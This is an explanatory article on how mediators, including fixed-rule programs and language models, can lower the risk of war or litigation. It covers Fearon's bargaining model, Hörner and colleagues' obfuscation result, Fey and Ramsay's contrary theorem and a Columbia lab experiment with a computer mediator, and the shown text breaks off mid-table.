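# AI systems as mediators in disputes between firms and between states

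## What a mediator does, and why disputes turn into costly conflict

In mediation, a third party helps two sides reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. Companies use it to stay out of court, and governments use it to prevent or stop wars. Mediators took part in 30% of international crises from 1918 to 2001, and in 46% of those from 1990 onwards, according to a count cited in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), an economic theory of how mediators lower the risk of war. Researchers have now begun to try large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as mediators. Whether such a system can help depends on what a mediator is for, which depends on why two parties who could have settled end up in court or at war.

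An intermediary is any third party, human or software, through which two disputing parties communicate or settle. A mediator is an intermediary that can recommend terms but cannot impose them, and an arbitrator is an intermediary whose decision binds the parties. A party that dislikes a mediator's proposal can walk away from it, but the law or the state backs an arbitrator's ruling. A dispute is bounded as long as it stays in bargaining, without spreading to new issues or turning into war, litigation or another costly conflict. A dispute can stay bounded without being resolved, as when two firms argue over a royalty for ten years and neither sues.

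### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

Suppose a manufacturer refuses to pay for a late shipment of parts. A facilitative mediator would have each company explain what the delay cost it and what it needs from the other, then leave them to work out terms. An evaluative mediator would go further and tell them how a court would probably read the delivery clause, and might suggest a settlement amount.

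The labels come from Leonard Riskin, a law professor who wanted to describe what working mediators do. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), he placed mediators on a grid. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other runs from a narrow definition of the problem (the unpaid invoice) to a broad one (how the two companies deal with each other).

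In *Facilitative Versus Evaluative Mediator Orientations*, Stulberg (1997) recounts the debate that the grid started, which is also relevant to software. Critics held that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms, because mediation exists so that the parties can understand each other and choose their own settlement, and a third party who assesses the case is doing a judge's work. Riskin answered that usage determines meaning, and that clients are better served by knowing which style they are buying. Practitioners told Stulberg that they switch between styles, sometimes within a single mediation.

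Stulberg objects that if the only test of an evaluative mediator is whether the parties accept the proposed terms, then nothing counts against a mediator who bullies them into signing. Settlement rate is also the easiest measure to score a program on, so a developer could build the same fault into an AI mediator without noticing. Riskin later criticised his own framework and proposed new grids in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). A more recent Wolters Kluwer blog post, *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, rejects both models as misleading. Their names are still useful here for two activities, helping people talk and telling them what their case is worth, though a given mediator may do both.

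### The puzzle of costly conflict

Either kind of mediation makes sense only if there is a deal to find. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, there always is one. Fighting destroys value, so however a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand. Saying that a government fought because it expected to gain more than it lost therefore explains little, since the other side could have offered it nearly as much without a war. An explanation of war also has to show why the two sides didn't reach such a deal.

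Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 10. A's expected payoff from fighting is 60 − 10 = 50, and B's is 40 − 10 = 30. Both sides do better than fighting if A gets more than 50 and B gets more than 30, so any share for A between 50 and 70 works. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In his notation, with the prize scaled to 1, it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

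The result depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, even if the parties disagree about its value; neither side prefers a gamble to a certain payoff equal to the gamble's average value; and the prize can be divided.

The same logic applies outside war. Fearon notes that his analysis parallels work in law and economics on why some lawsuits reach trial when the parties could have settled and saved the fees, and Hörner and colleagues extend the comparison to strikes. But a state that loses a war can lose territory or its government, and a firm that loses a lawsuit usually can't lose anything comparable, so evidence about one kind of dispute doesn't automatically hold for the other.

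### Three reasons why the deal gets missed

Fearon's leading explanation is private information, something one party knows and the other doesn't, combined with a reason to lie about it. Suppose B can't tell how strong A is. A's chance of winning may be 0.6, or 0.8 if it has a hidden advantage. The stronger A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight, so it will accept nothing less. If B offers 55, the weaker A accepts and the stronger A fights, even though any share for A between 70 and 90 would have left both sides better off than fighting.

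B could play safe and offer 70, but it would then give up more than it needs to if A is weak. An offer of 70 leaves B with 30 whatever A's strength. An offer of 55 leaves B with 45 if A is weak, and with 10 on average if A is strong and fights (a 0.2 chance at 100, less the cost of 10). The lower offer is better for B on average if B thinks the chance that A is strong is below three in seven, or about 43%. B can therefore reason correctly and still end up in a fight that leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have.

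A can't solve the problem by saying how strong it is, because the weaker A would gain 15 by passing itself off as the stronger one, so B has no reason to believe the claim from either. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it carries no penalty and nobody can check it. Fearon proves that in his model cheap talk changes neither the uninformed side's demand nor the risk of war, provided that side doesn't pick its demand at random. Costly signals can do better. A government that mobilises its army shows that it is willing to fight, because a less determined government might not dare to mobilise. But mobilisation works as a signal largely because it creates a real danger of war.

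Fearon's main illustration is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To hide how firmly he supported Austria, the German chancellor pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may have understood too late that Germany needed a stronger warning. A party can use an offer of mediation as cover, so making the offer may not be enough.

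The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows a further difficulty. Japan's leaders thought they had an even chance of winning if they attacked at once, while Russia's were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan had good reasons for its view, including far better intelligence, and was willing to compromise, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake. The Russians wouldn't have believed a bare claim about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it. A trustworthy go-between looks most useful in cases like this, where one side has true information that it can't safely share with its opponent.

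Fights can also break out between parties that have no secrets from each other, because they lack commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to an act one may later prefer to avoid. In the earlier example, everybody knows that A's chance of winning is 0.6. If attacking first brings an advantage, so that A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, then A needs at least 65 to leave B in peace, and B will let A have at most 55. Both would still prefer some divisions to a war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first.

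Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause war on their own. He gives more weight to shifts in power. If A is growing stronger, it may promise not to demand more from B later, but B knows that A will have good reason to break that promise. B may then fight now rather than accept a worse peace later. Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union fits this pattern, because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Firms have less of this problem because they can write promises into contracts that courts can enforce, whereas no comparable authority enforces promises between states.

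The remaining cause is a prize that the parties can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but rarely convincing, because parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, and the example shows why that is plausible. If A and B draw lots for the whole prize and A has a 0.6 chance of winning, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B beforehand, which is better for each than fighting. Afterward the loser has nothing, while a fight would still be worth 50 to A or 30 to B, so the lottery settles the dispute only if something holds the loser to the result.

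Fearon's account has two limits that matter for judging mediators. He deliberately leaves out leaders who act from anger or bias and leaders who gain from a war while others bear its costs, though he says both are doubtless important. He also concedes that private information and weak commitment are always present between states, so their presence can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. If that is right, a single dispute that stayed peaceful under a mediator is very weak evidence that the mediator helped. Better evidence would require comparing many disputes, some with a mediator and some without.

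### Four jobs, and the forms of AI that might do them

If disputes turn costly for these reasons, an intermediary has four jobs. It gathers information, often in a caucus (a confidential meeting with one party). It passes on some of that information and withholds the rest. It proposes terms, including side payments or trades that the parties have missed. And it may help hold the parties to their agreement, though a mediator has no power of its own to enforce one. Software can take on these jobs in at least five forms, which differ considerably in how many of the jobs they cover.

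The simplest is a fixed-rule mediator, a program that turns the parties' reports into recommendations by a published rule. In the example, A would privately report whether it is weak or strong, and the program would recommend a division. Hörner and colleagues model the mediator as a rule of this kind, applied to confidential reports, although they had human mediators in mind. Such a program needs no skill with language, but somebody must specify beforehand what the dispute is about and which reports are possible.

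A language-model mediator has no such restriction, because it reads whatever the parties write and composes its own interventions. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared one with novice human mediators and with no mediator in live disputes between people. They measured, among other things, how far it reduced negative emotion, which is one of the causes of conflict that Fearon set aside. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, split the work into judging, where the model assesses how fair and how heated a conversation is, and steering, where it writes a message to calm it. They used arguments on Reddit, which are very different from contract disputes and even more different from border disputes.

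Software can also assist a human mediator without taking part in the joint meeting. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a language model for pre-mediation, the preparatory stage in which a mediator learns what the dispute is about and what each side cares about most. The paper reports two studies that compare the model with a human mediator, both about preparing for a conflict between roommates. Software used this way mostly gathers information, and the human mediator decides what to do with it.

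In arbitration, an AI system can draft the binding decision, called an award, for a human arbitrator to check and sign. The arbitrator keeps the authority to decide, but how much of the judgment is also theirs depends on how closely they read the draft.

In the last form, the parties hand an agent control over some of their actions. A buyer might deposit the price with a program that releases it once the goods arrive, so that neither side has to trust the other's promise. This is the only one of the five forms that deals directly with the commitment problem. However, the agent is no longer a mediator in the sense defined above, because once it controls the money, its decision binds the parties. Two firms can place a payment with such an agent fairly easily, but it is much harder to say what a state could hand over that would stop it from using its army.

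## How a mediator without power can lower the risk of conflict

In 1991, the economist Roger Myerson showed that a fixed-rule mediator can make peace more likely even though it has no money to add to a deal, can't punish a party that refuses one, and knows only what the parties tell it about the dispute. A party that hides its weakness from its opponent would seem to have the same reason to hide it from the mediator, which will use the information to propose terms. Myerson's key idea was obfuscation, in which the mediator learns how strong each side is, then recommends terms without revealing to either side the other's type, meaning its privately known strength.

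Hörner and colleagues built their model of war on this idea. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila simplified it for an experiment in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), and the main example below uses their numbers.

### The model

Two parties dispute a pie of size 1. If they fight, the pie shrinks to θ < 1. Each party is strong with probability q and weak with probability 1 − q, independently of the other. Both know q, but each knows only its own type. When two parties of the same type fight, each expects θ/2. When a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party expects a share p > 1/2 of what is left. Casella and colleagues set p = 1, so the strong party takes all that is left. If θ = 0.7, two parties of the same type each expect 0.35 from a fight, while a strong party fighting a weak one gets 0.7 and the weak party gets nothing.

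Before anyone fights, each party privately reports "weak" or "strong" to the mediator. The mediator can't verify the reports, and lying carries no direct penalty. The mediator then uses a rule that both parties know to recommend a division, or it quits. Each party accepts or rejects the recommendation, and they fight unless both accept.

Although real mediators hold many meetings, a model can use a single one-word report from each party. According to the revelation principle, some simple rule of this kind can achieve whatever a more elaborate procedure achieves, with both parties reporting truthfully and accepting what the mediator recommends. The best simple rule therefore marks the limit of what any mediator could do in this setting, provided the mediator can bind itself to the rule.

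A mediator is needed only if a strong party would reject an equal split. Suppose a strong party doesn't know whether its opponent is strong. It expects (1 − q)θ + qθ/2 from a fight, where q is the probability that the opponent is strong and θ is the share of the pie that survives the fight. For θ = 0.7 and q = 1/2, that is 0.525, so it would rather fight than accept half the pie. If θ stays at 0.7 but q exceeds 4/7 (about 57%), a strong opponent is likely enough that both parties accept an equal split without a mediator.

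If the parties reveal nothing, the best proposal at q = 1/2 gives 0.7 to one side and 0.3 to the other. The first side accepts whatever its type, and the second accepts only if it is weak, so the probability of peace is 1/2.

### Two constraints and the need to quit

To do better, the mediator has to get truthful reports. But a strong party will fight unless it gets better terms than a weak one would, so a weak party may claim to be strong. Recommending terms that a strong party will accept therefore makes it harder to get truthful reports.

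Consider rules under which two weak reports always lead to an equal split. When one report is weak and the other strong, the mediator recommends θ for the strong side and 1 − θ for the weak side with probability m, and an equal split otherwise. When both reports are strong, it recommends an equal split with probability s and otherwise quits, which leads to war. A weak party tells the truth if

(1 − q)·½ + q·[m(1 − θ) + (1 − m)·½] ≥ (1 − q)·[mθ + (1 − m)·½] + q·s·½

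The left side of the condition is what a weak party expects to get if it admits it is weak. Against a weak opponent it gets half, and against a strong one it gets either the small share or half. The right side is what it expects to get if it claims to be strong. Against a weak opponent it then gets either the large share or half. Against a strong opponent it gets half if the mediator makes a proposal, and nothing if the mediator quits and the two fight. With θ = 0.7 and q = 1/2, the condition reduces to s ≤ 1 − 0.8m.

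The second constraint concerns a strong party that receives an offer of one half. It can't tell whether its opponent is also strong, or is weak and has benefited from the mediator's generosity. If w is the probability that the opponent is weak, given this offer, the strong party accepts when

½ ≥ wθ + (1 − w)θ/2, where w = (1 − q)(1 − m) / [(1 − q)(1 − m) + qs]

In the example this means that w can be at most 3/7, or equivalently that s ≥ (4/3)(1 − m).

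Under these rules war happens only when both parties are strong and the mediator quits, so the best rule makes s as large as it can. The first constraint allows a larger s when m is smaller, because lying pays less if "strong" reports bring the large share less often. But if m falls too far, an equal split becomes a sign of a weak opponent, and strong parties reject it. The two constraints meet at m = 5/8 and s = 1/2, which gives the rule that Casella and colleagues used:

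| Reports | Recommendation | Probability of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | 1 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak with probability 5/8; otherwise equal split | 1 |
| Both strong | Equal split with probability 1/2; otherwise the mediator quits | 1/2 |

An honest weak party gets 0.5 from a weak opponent. From a strong one, it gets 0.3 five times in eight and 0.5 three times in eight, which averages 0.375. Overall, it expects (0.5 + 0.375)/2 = 0.4375. If it lies, it averages 0.625 against a weak opponent and 0.25 against a strong one, which also comes to 0.4375, so it gains nothing by lying.

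A strong party that is offered 0.5 faces a weak opponent with probability 3/7 and a strong one with probability 4/7. Its expected payoff from fighting is 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, equal to the offer, so it is just willing to accept. Both parties are strong in a quarter of disputes, and the mediator quits in half of those, so the probability of war is 1/8 and the probability of peace is 7/8.

The mediator sometimes has to quit after two strong reports, even though this leads to some wars between strong parties, because otherwise nothing would deter a weak party from exaggerating its strength. If the mediator always proposed an equal split in that case, lying would be worth 0.5625 to a weak party, while honesty would still be worth 0.4375. Every weak party would then claim to be strong, so the reports would carry no information and strong parties would go back to refusing equal splits.

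Only weak parties benefit from the rule. A strong party expects 0.525 under it, the same as if every dispute ended in a fight. A weak party expects 0.4375, compared with 0.175 if every dispute ended in a fight.

The optimal rule leaves both parties exactly indifferent at the decisions that matter, which is a risk if people misjudge or experiment. A designer can make both honesty and acceptance strictly better than the alternatives by accepting a slightly lower chance of peace. With m = 0.7 and s = 0.42, for example, the same arithmetic gives a probability of peace of 0.855.

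### What secrecy adds to direct talks

The two parties could also announce their types to each other at a peace conference. The conference then either produces a proposal or fails, with probabilities that depend on the announcements. Hörner and colleagues compare mediation with the best outcome of such talks in which both parties tell the truth.

In direct talks, a strong party that hears its opponent admit weakness refuses anything below 0.7. Unequal reports must therefore always lead to the unequal split, so m = 1. The truth-telling constraint then limits s to at most 0.2, so a conference between two strong parties has to fail four times in five. War has probability 1/4 × 4/5 = 0.2, and peace 0.80. (This figure is calculated here from the constraints in Hörner and colleagues' model and agrees with their general formula.) Mediation thus cuts the risk of war from 20% to 12.5%, entirely by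 keeping a strong party unsure whether its opponent is weak.

The 0.80 figure may overstate what direct talks can achieve, because it assumes that the parties can hold a fair public lottery on whether the conference fails. In theory they can run one themselves. Each side names a number between 0 and 1 at the same time, then they add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't control the result. But both sides must then treat a bad draw as the end of the talks, even when a deal is still available. Casella and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the optimum in practice without an explicit public lottery.

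Hörner and colleagues proved that mediation does better than direct talks only when those talks are simple. They also show that parties who sometimes lie at random can't match the mediator in a single exchange, and their simulations suggest that a second round doesn't help. They concede that no theorem rules out gains from much longer conversations.

Obfuscation doesn't help in every dispute. When q = 1/3, weak parties are more common, so a weak party that claims to be strong is more likely to face a weak opponent and win the large share. The mediator therefore has to punish such claims more severely. It quits whenever both parties report that they are strong. When the reports differ, it recommends a 0.7/0.3 split with probability 3/4 and otherwise quits. Under these rules, a weak party expects about 0.408 whether or not it lies. Two strong parties meet with probability 1/9 and always fight,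 and unequal parties meet with probability 4/9 and fight a quarter of the time. War has probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, so peace has probability 7/9, or about 78%.

Under this rule, the mediator cannot obfuscate. Two parties that both report being strong are never offered an equal split, so a strong party offered one half would know that its opponent is weak, and it would fight. Every recommendation reveals both types, so the parties lose nothing by announcing their types openly. Direct talks with a public lottery therefore also reach a 7/9 probability of peace. For θ = 0.7 and p = 1, obfuscation helps only when q lies between 0.4 and 4/7. Peace is also less likely at q = 1/3 than at q = 1/2, even though fewer parties are strong.

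If war is more destructive, the mediator also has to hide the opponent's strength from a party that reports being weak. With θ = 0.6, a strong party gets only 0.3 from fighting another strong one, less than the 0.4 that the mediator would offer a weak party in an unequal pair. A strong party may therefore be tempted to report that it is weak. It would then accept an offer of 0.4, which reveals that its opponent is strong, but attack if offered an equal split, which reveals that its opponent is weak. With q = 1/5, misreporting in this way would give it an expected 0.56, compared with 0.54 for reporting honestly.

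A mediator can defeat this trick by sometimes giving two weak parties an unequal split as well. For example, it can recommend an equal split three quarters of the time and otherwise favour one side at random. A party offered 0.4 can then no longer be sure that its opponent is strong, so the trick is no longer worthwhile. Hörner and colleagues' formulas give a probability of peace of 0.96 with this mediator and about 0.92 in direct talks. When p = 1 and θ is below two thirds, mediation beats direct talks at every q for which there is a war to prevent.

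### Why enforcement adds nothing in this model

Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model the best mediator achieves the same probability of peace as the best arbitrator. This holds even though an arbitrator can impose terms that a mediator could never get a strong party to accept.

In the main example, the arbitrator would give a strong party 0.625 and its weak opponent 0.375 whenever their reports differ. The strong party would then know that its opponent is weak and would prefer to fight for 0.7, but the ruling binds it. It would reject 0.625 from a mediator, whose proposals aren't binding. The mediator can instead recommend giving the strong party 0.7 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, which averages 0.625. The strong party accepts 0.7 because a fight would bring no more, and it accepts 0.5 because it can't tell which kind of opponent it faces. Everything else stays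 the same, so the probability of peace is 7/8 with either the arbitrator or the mediator.

The result has two limits. Arbitration in the model is voluntary, so an arbitrator must offer a strong party at least the 0.525 that it expects from fighting. A court that can compel a defendant to appear doesn't face that constraint. The model also assumes that a dispute ends once the parties accept an agreement, so the theorem shows that a mediator doesn't need force to get them to agree, but it doesn't cover whether they keep the agreement. States may break an agreement later when their relative power shifts, as in Fearon's account of commitment.

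Effective mediation might also encourage states to arm, since stronger parties get better terms. *Mediation and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2012) examines this possibility by adding an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to arm. In this model, a mediator who ignores the effect on arming does as well as an ideal institution that considers it and can enforce settlements, as long as joining that institution is voluntary. When arming costs little, mediation also does strictly better than direct talks.

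The example suggests that this happens because the mediator protects weak parties, which reduces the reward for arming. Under mediation, a strong party expects 0.525 and a weak one 0.4375, so strength is worth 0.0875. In the best direct talks, a strong party expects 0.54 and a weak one 0.40, so strength is worth 0.14.

### Keeping reports secret and being ready to quit

Obfuscation works only if a strong party never finds out what its opponent reported. Hörner and colleagues have in mind a mediator who meets each side in a caucus, keeps what they say confidential, and then brings the parties together to receive a proposal, though the mediator's rule for choosing the proposal can be public.

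If reports unexpectedly leak before the parties decide whether to accept a proposed split, strong parties reject every equal split with a weak opponent, and the probability of peace drops from 0.875 to about 0.69. If weak parties expect a leak, they stop telling the truth, because honesty is then worth only about 0.34 to them, while lying is still worth 0.4375. A mediator that seems likely to leak can therefore lose the information it needs, even if it has never revealed anything.

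The other condition, that the mediator commit to its rule, is harder to meet. When both parties have truthfully reported that they are strong, the mediator knows that they would accept an equal split, which gives each of them 0.5 where a fight would give 0.35. Half the time, the rule still requires the mediator to quit, and the fight that follows destroys 0.3 of the pie. A mediator that cares about peace will want to make one more proposal instead, but if the parties foresee that, the rule stops working.

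A mediator who seeks peace in every case can't improve on direct talks if the parties report truthfully, whatever it proposes. Hörner and colleagues show this in the online appendix to the working paper. If every dispute ended in agreement, strong and weak parties would have to receive the same share on average, or one type would gain by imitating the other. The two sides' shares add up to one, so that average can't exceed a half, but a strong party expects more than a half from fighting. An arbitrator who can't commit to quitting does no better, because strong parties would refuse to take part. Casella and colleagues likewise show that truthful reporting brings less peace when the mediator can't commit, though they can't rule out that an arrangement with partly untruthful reports would do better.

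Hörner and colleagues also looked for signs that real mediators quit. They used a dataset of 134 settlement attempts in disputes between states, and counted a mediator as having quit if an attempt failed and it didn't start another between the same parties for at least ten years. This happened after about 42% of failed attempts. Mediators do leave, then, but those who don't return may have lost interest or not been invited, which isn't the same as carrying out a threat made in advance. Hörner and colleagues don't consider the evidence conclusive.

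Hörner and colleagues' case study of Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, comes closer to the theory. When Annan mediated after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, he first obtained assurances that other governments would back his talks and not sponsor rival ones. He warned the two sides that he wouldn't be available forever, and he suspended the talks when they stalled. Hörner and colleagues write that the parties then engaged with more urgency. Annan later resigned as envoy to Syria after both sides, each backed by different outside powers, broke his peace plan.

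The assurances in Kenya may have mattered as much as the warning, because a threat to quit has little effect if another mediator is waiting. Annan's threat also differed from the one in the model, since he reacted to delay and not to two confidential claims of strength. A program could follow the model's rule exactly, but the parties would still have to believe that nobody would change the rule when it was time to quit.

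### When the secret is a party's own cost of war

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach the opposite conclusion about mediators who rely on what the parties tell them. In their model, each side knows the probability of victory but not the other side's cost of fighting. They prove that such a mediator can bring about only outcomes that the parties could also reach by talking to each other. The theorem holds for any bargaining procedure in which each side can always choose to fight, whether or not the mediator is biased.

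In their example, with country 1's chance of winning a war set at 0.4, country 1 makes a single demand, which country 2 accepts or rejects. Country 1's cost of war is 0.1. Country 2's is either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 2 accepts a demand of up to 0.5 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. If country 1 demands 0.5, it is certain to get it. If it demands 0.9, it has an equal chance of getting 0.9 or a war worth 0.3, which averages 0.6. It therefore makes the higher demand and accepts a 50% risk of war.

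A mediator could ask country 2 about its cost. If country 1 can infer the answer from what the mediator says, a high-cost country 2 does better by pretending that its cost is low, because country 1 then demands 0.5 instead of 0.9. The mediator therefore doesn't get an honest answer. If country 1 can't infer the answer, it knows no more than before and still demands 0.9, so the mediator can obtain the information but can't use it to change the demand.

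The two results differ because one side's secret affects what war is worth to the other side in only one of the models. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong party doesn't know what a war would be worth to it, because that depends on whether its opponent is weak. A mediator that keeps it uncertain can get it to accept a share it would otherwise refuse. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each side knows what a war is worth to it, because the other side's cost doesn't change its result. The mediator therefore can't get it to accept an offer worse than war by concealing information.

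Meirowitz and colleagues also point out that Hörner and colleagues let the parties only accept the mediator's recommendation or fight, while Fey and Ramsay add the mediator to whatever bargaining the parties would have done anyway. The gains from obfuscation may disappear if one side can still make a take-it-or-leave-it demand after hearing the recommendation. But this difference isn't the whole explanation, because Meirowitz and colleagues describe a bargaining game in which both parties propose a settlement at the same time and a mediator still helps if the secrets concern strength.

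A mediator therefore has to know what kind of secret is blocking a deal. The number of missiles a state has hidden changes what a war would be worth to both sides, whereas its leaders' tolerance for casualties may change only what the war would be worth to their own side. The word "resolve" can refer to either kind of secret. Lawsuits are similar, though neither paper models them. A document that would sway the judge changes what a trial is worth to both firms, while one firm's fear of bad publicity mainly changes what the trial is worth to that firm.

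Both models assume that each party knows its own position from the start. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) drops that assumption. Its mediator goes back and forth between the parties, helps each one work out privately what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms. In the model, repeated private meetings always allow an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. A mediator may thus be useful even when the parties' only secret is how much a settlement is worth to each of them, if they are still working that out.

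Fey and Ramsay also tested their prediction on records of 688 international crises. Mediators who only passed information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while more forceful kinds of mediation did. Fey and Ramsay also cite Savun (2008), who estimated that mediation succeeds 40% of the time when the mediator has a lot of independent information and 1% when it has none. But she measured information by a mediator's diplomatic, trade and alliance ties to the disputants, and such ties also bring influence, so the mediator's power may explain part of the gap.

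In an experiment that Fey and Ramsay describe, students played out a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only pass messages and discuss ideas raised the chance of an agreement, but they didn't improve the payoffs or shorten the crisis. These studies classify mediators by what they knew or could offer, not by how they used what the parties told them in confidence, so they don't show whether obfuscation works.

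## A laboratory test with a computer as mediator

A laboratory experiment can test obfuscation directly, because the experimenters assign each side's strength, see every report and fix the mediator's rule. Casella and colleagues ran one at Columbia University with a computer mediator that applied the best rule from Hörner and colleagues' model. The computer kept every report secret and quit whenever the rule required it to, both of which are hard for a human mediator. Weak parties admitted their weakness more often to the computer than to their opponents, but disputes ended in peace no more often than when the two sides talked directly.

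### How the experiment worked

The experiment had 12 sessions with 12 subjects each, most of them undergraduates at Columbia and Barnard College. In half of the sessions a subject had a 1/2 chance of being strong in each round (q = 1/2), and in the other half a 1/3 chance. The pie was 100 points and shrank to 70 in a fight, as in the main example of the previous section.

At the start of a round with the computer, a subject learns from her screen whether she is strong or weak. She doesn't know who in the room her opponent is or whether that person is strong. She sends the computer one of three messages: high, low or silence. The computer treats silence as a claim of strength with probability q and as an admission of weakness otherwise. Its rule stays on the lab's screen throughout, so she can look up what each pair of reports leads to. The computer then either quits or recommends 30, 50 or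 70 points for her and the rest for her opponent. The two subjects fight if the computer quits or if either of them rejects the recommendation. She then learns her payoff, and in the next round she gets a new opponent and a new draw of strength.

In direct talks, the two subjects send the same messages to each other. Each then demands 30, 50 or 70 points or walks out. If the demands total 100 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they fight.

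After ten practice rounds without messages, every subject played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 with the computer. Half of the sessions began with direct talks and half with the computer. Between these two parts, the subjects took turns as mediator for 30 rounds. Five randomly chosen rounds counted for payment, at $10 per 100 points, so a fight in one of those rounds cost the pair $3 in total. Subjects earned $28 on average, including $10 for turning up.

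### More honesty, but no more peace

| | Direct talks | Computer | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 1/2** | | | |
| Weak parties admitting weakness | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| Disputes ending in peace | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| **q = 1/3** | | | |
| Weak parties admitting weakness | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Disputes ending in peace | 49% | 46% | 40% |

In theory, the computer's rule can bring peace in 87.5% of disputes at q = 1/2 and in 78% at q = 1/3. The observed rates were about 32 percentage points lower in both cases. The small gap between the computer and direct talks isn't statistically significant. Peace became only slightly more common as participants gained experience during a session.

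Direct talks, by contrast, did roughly as well as theory predicts. In Hörner and colleagues' model, direct talks can bring peace in 80% of disputes at q = 1/2, but this depends on a public lottery, which the subjects didn't have. Casella and colleagues therefore looked for equilibria of the talks as the subjects held them, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no party could gain by changing only its own choices. The equilibria they describe give peace in 59% of disputes at q = 1/2, and in 44% or 35% at q = 1/3. So the computer had far more room to improve on direct talks than the theoretical gap between 80% and 87.5% suggests, but it did not improve on them.

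Even the practice rounds, in which nobody could send a message, ended in peace 56% of the time at q = 1/2 and 53% at q = 1/3. Subjects always played these rounds first, so comparing them with the later rounds is rough, and Casella and colleagues don't do it. But there is no sign here that either kind of communication prevented fights.

The human mediators were untrained fellow subjects. A mediator earned 60 points if both sides accepted the recommendation, 20 if either rejected it, and 40 for quitting, which gave mediators a reason to quit when they expected a rejection. Nobody told them to follow a particular rule, though half of them had seen the computer's rule in earlier rounds. Their recommendations were broadly similar to the computer's, and they quit more often at q = 1/3, as the best rule does. They were more lenient when both sides claimed to be strong. At q = 1/2 they quit in 36%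 of those cases, while the rule requires 50%.

Peace was significantly less common with human mediators than in direct talks, and the gap was largest when both parties were weak. Honesty and peace were both more common with the computer than with human mediators. The comparison can't show which of the computer's advantages mattered, because the human mediators had no published rule, couldn't commit to quitting, and changed from round to round.

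### Why strong parties kept fighting

At q = 1/2, some of the extra fights happened because weak parties still claimed to be strong, which made the computer quit more often. It would quit in 12.5% of disputes if everyone told the truth, but in about 20% given the reports subjects actually sent.

The larger part came from rejected recommendations. Strong parties who had reported truthfully turned down 36% of the equal splits the computer recommended. Based on the reported frequencies, the peace rate would have risen from 55% to about 73% if strong parties had accepted every equal split and nothing else had changed.

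Part of the explanation is that the same rule has several equilibria, and the theory describes only the most peaceful one. Suppose everybody reports truthfully but strong parties reject every equal split. A strong party's answer to an equal split then matters only if its opponent accepts, and only weak opponents do. Fighting a weak opponent is worth 70 points, so the strong party does better by rejecting the split. Nobody gains by behaving differently, yet peace falls to 56%. At q = 1/3, the equilibria range from no peace at all to the full 78%. Publishing the rule therefore doesn't determine how the parties will respond, because each side's best response depends on what it expects the other to do.

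The peaceful equilibrium at q = 1/2 breaks down if anybody lies at all. The rule leaves a strong party exactly indifferent between accepting half and fighting, so it will accept half only if the chance that its opponent is weak is no higher than 3/7. When weak parties lie, that chance goes up.

Suppose that strong parties always tell the truth, while a share x of weak parties claim to be strong. A strong party that has reported truthfully gets an equal split with probability 1/2 if its opponent also reports strength, and with probability 3/8 if its opponent admits weakness. A weak opponent who lies is therefore more likely to end up with an equal split than one who is honest. Given an equal split, the chance that the opponent is weak is

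[(3/8)(1 − x) + x/2] / [1/2 + (3/8)(1 − x) + x/2] = (3 + x)/(7 + x)

A fight brings 70 points against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, which gives the following values:

| Weak parties who claim to be strong | Chance that the opponent is weak | Expected points from a fight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 50.0 |
| 10% | 43.7% | 50.3 |
| 38% | 45.8% | 51.0 |
| All | 50.0% | 52.5 |

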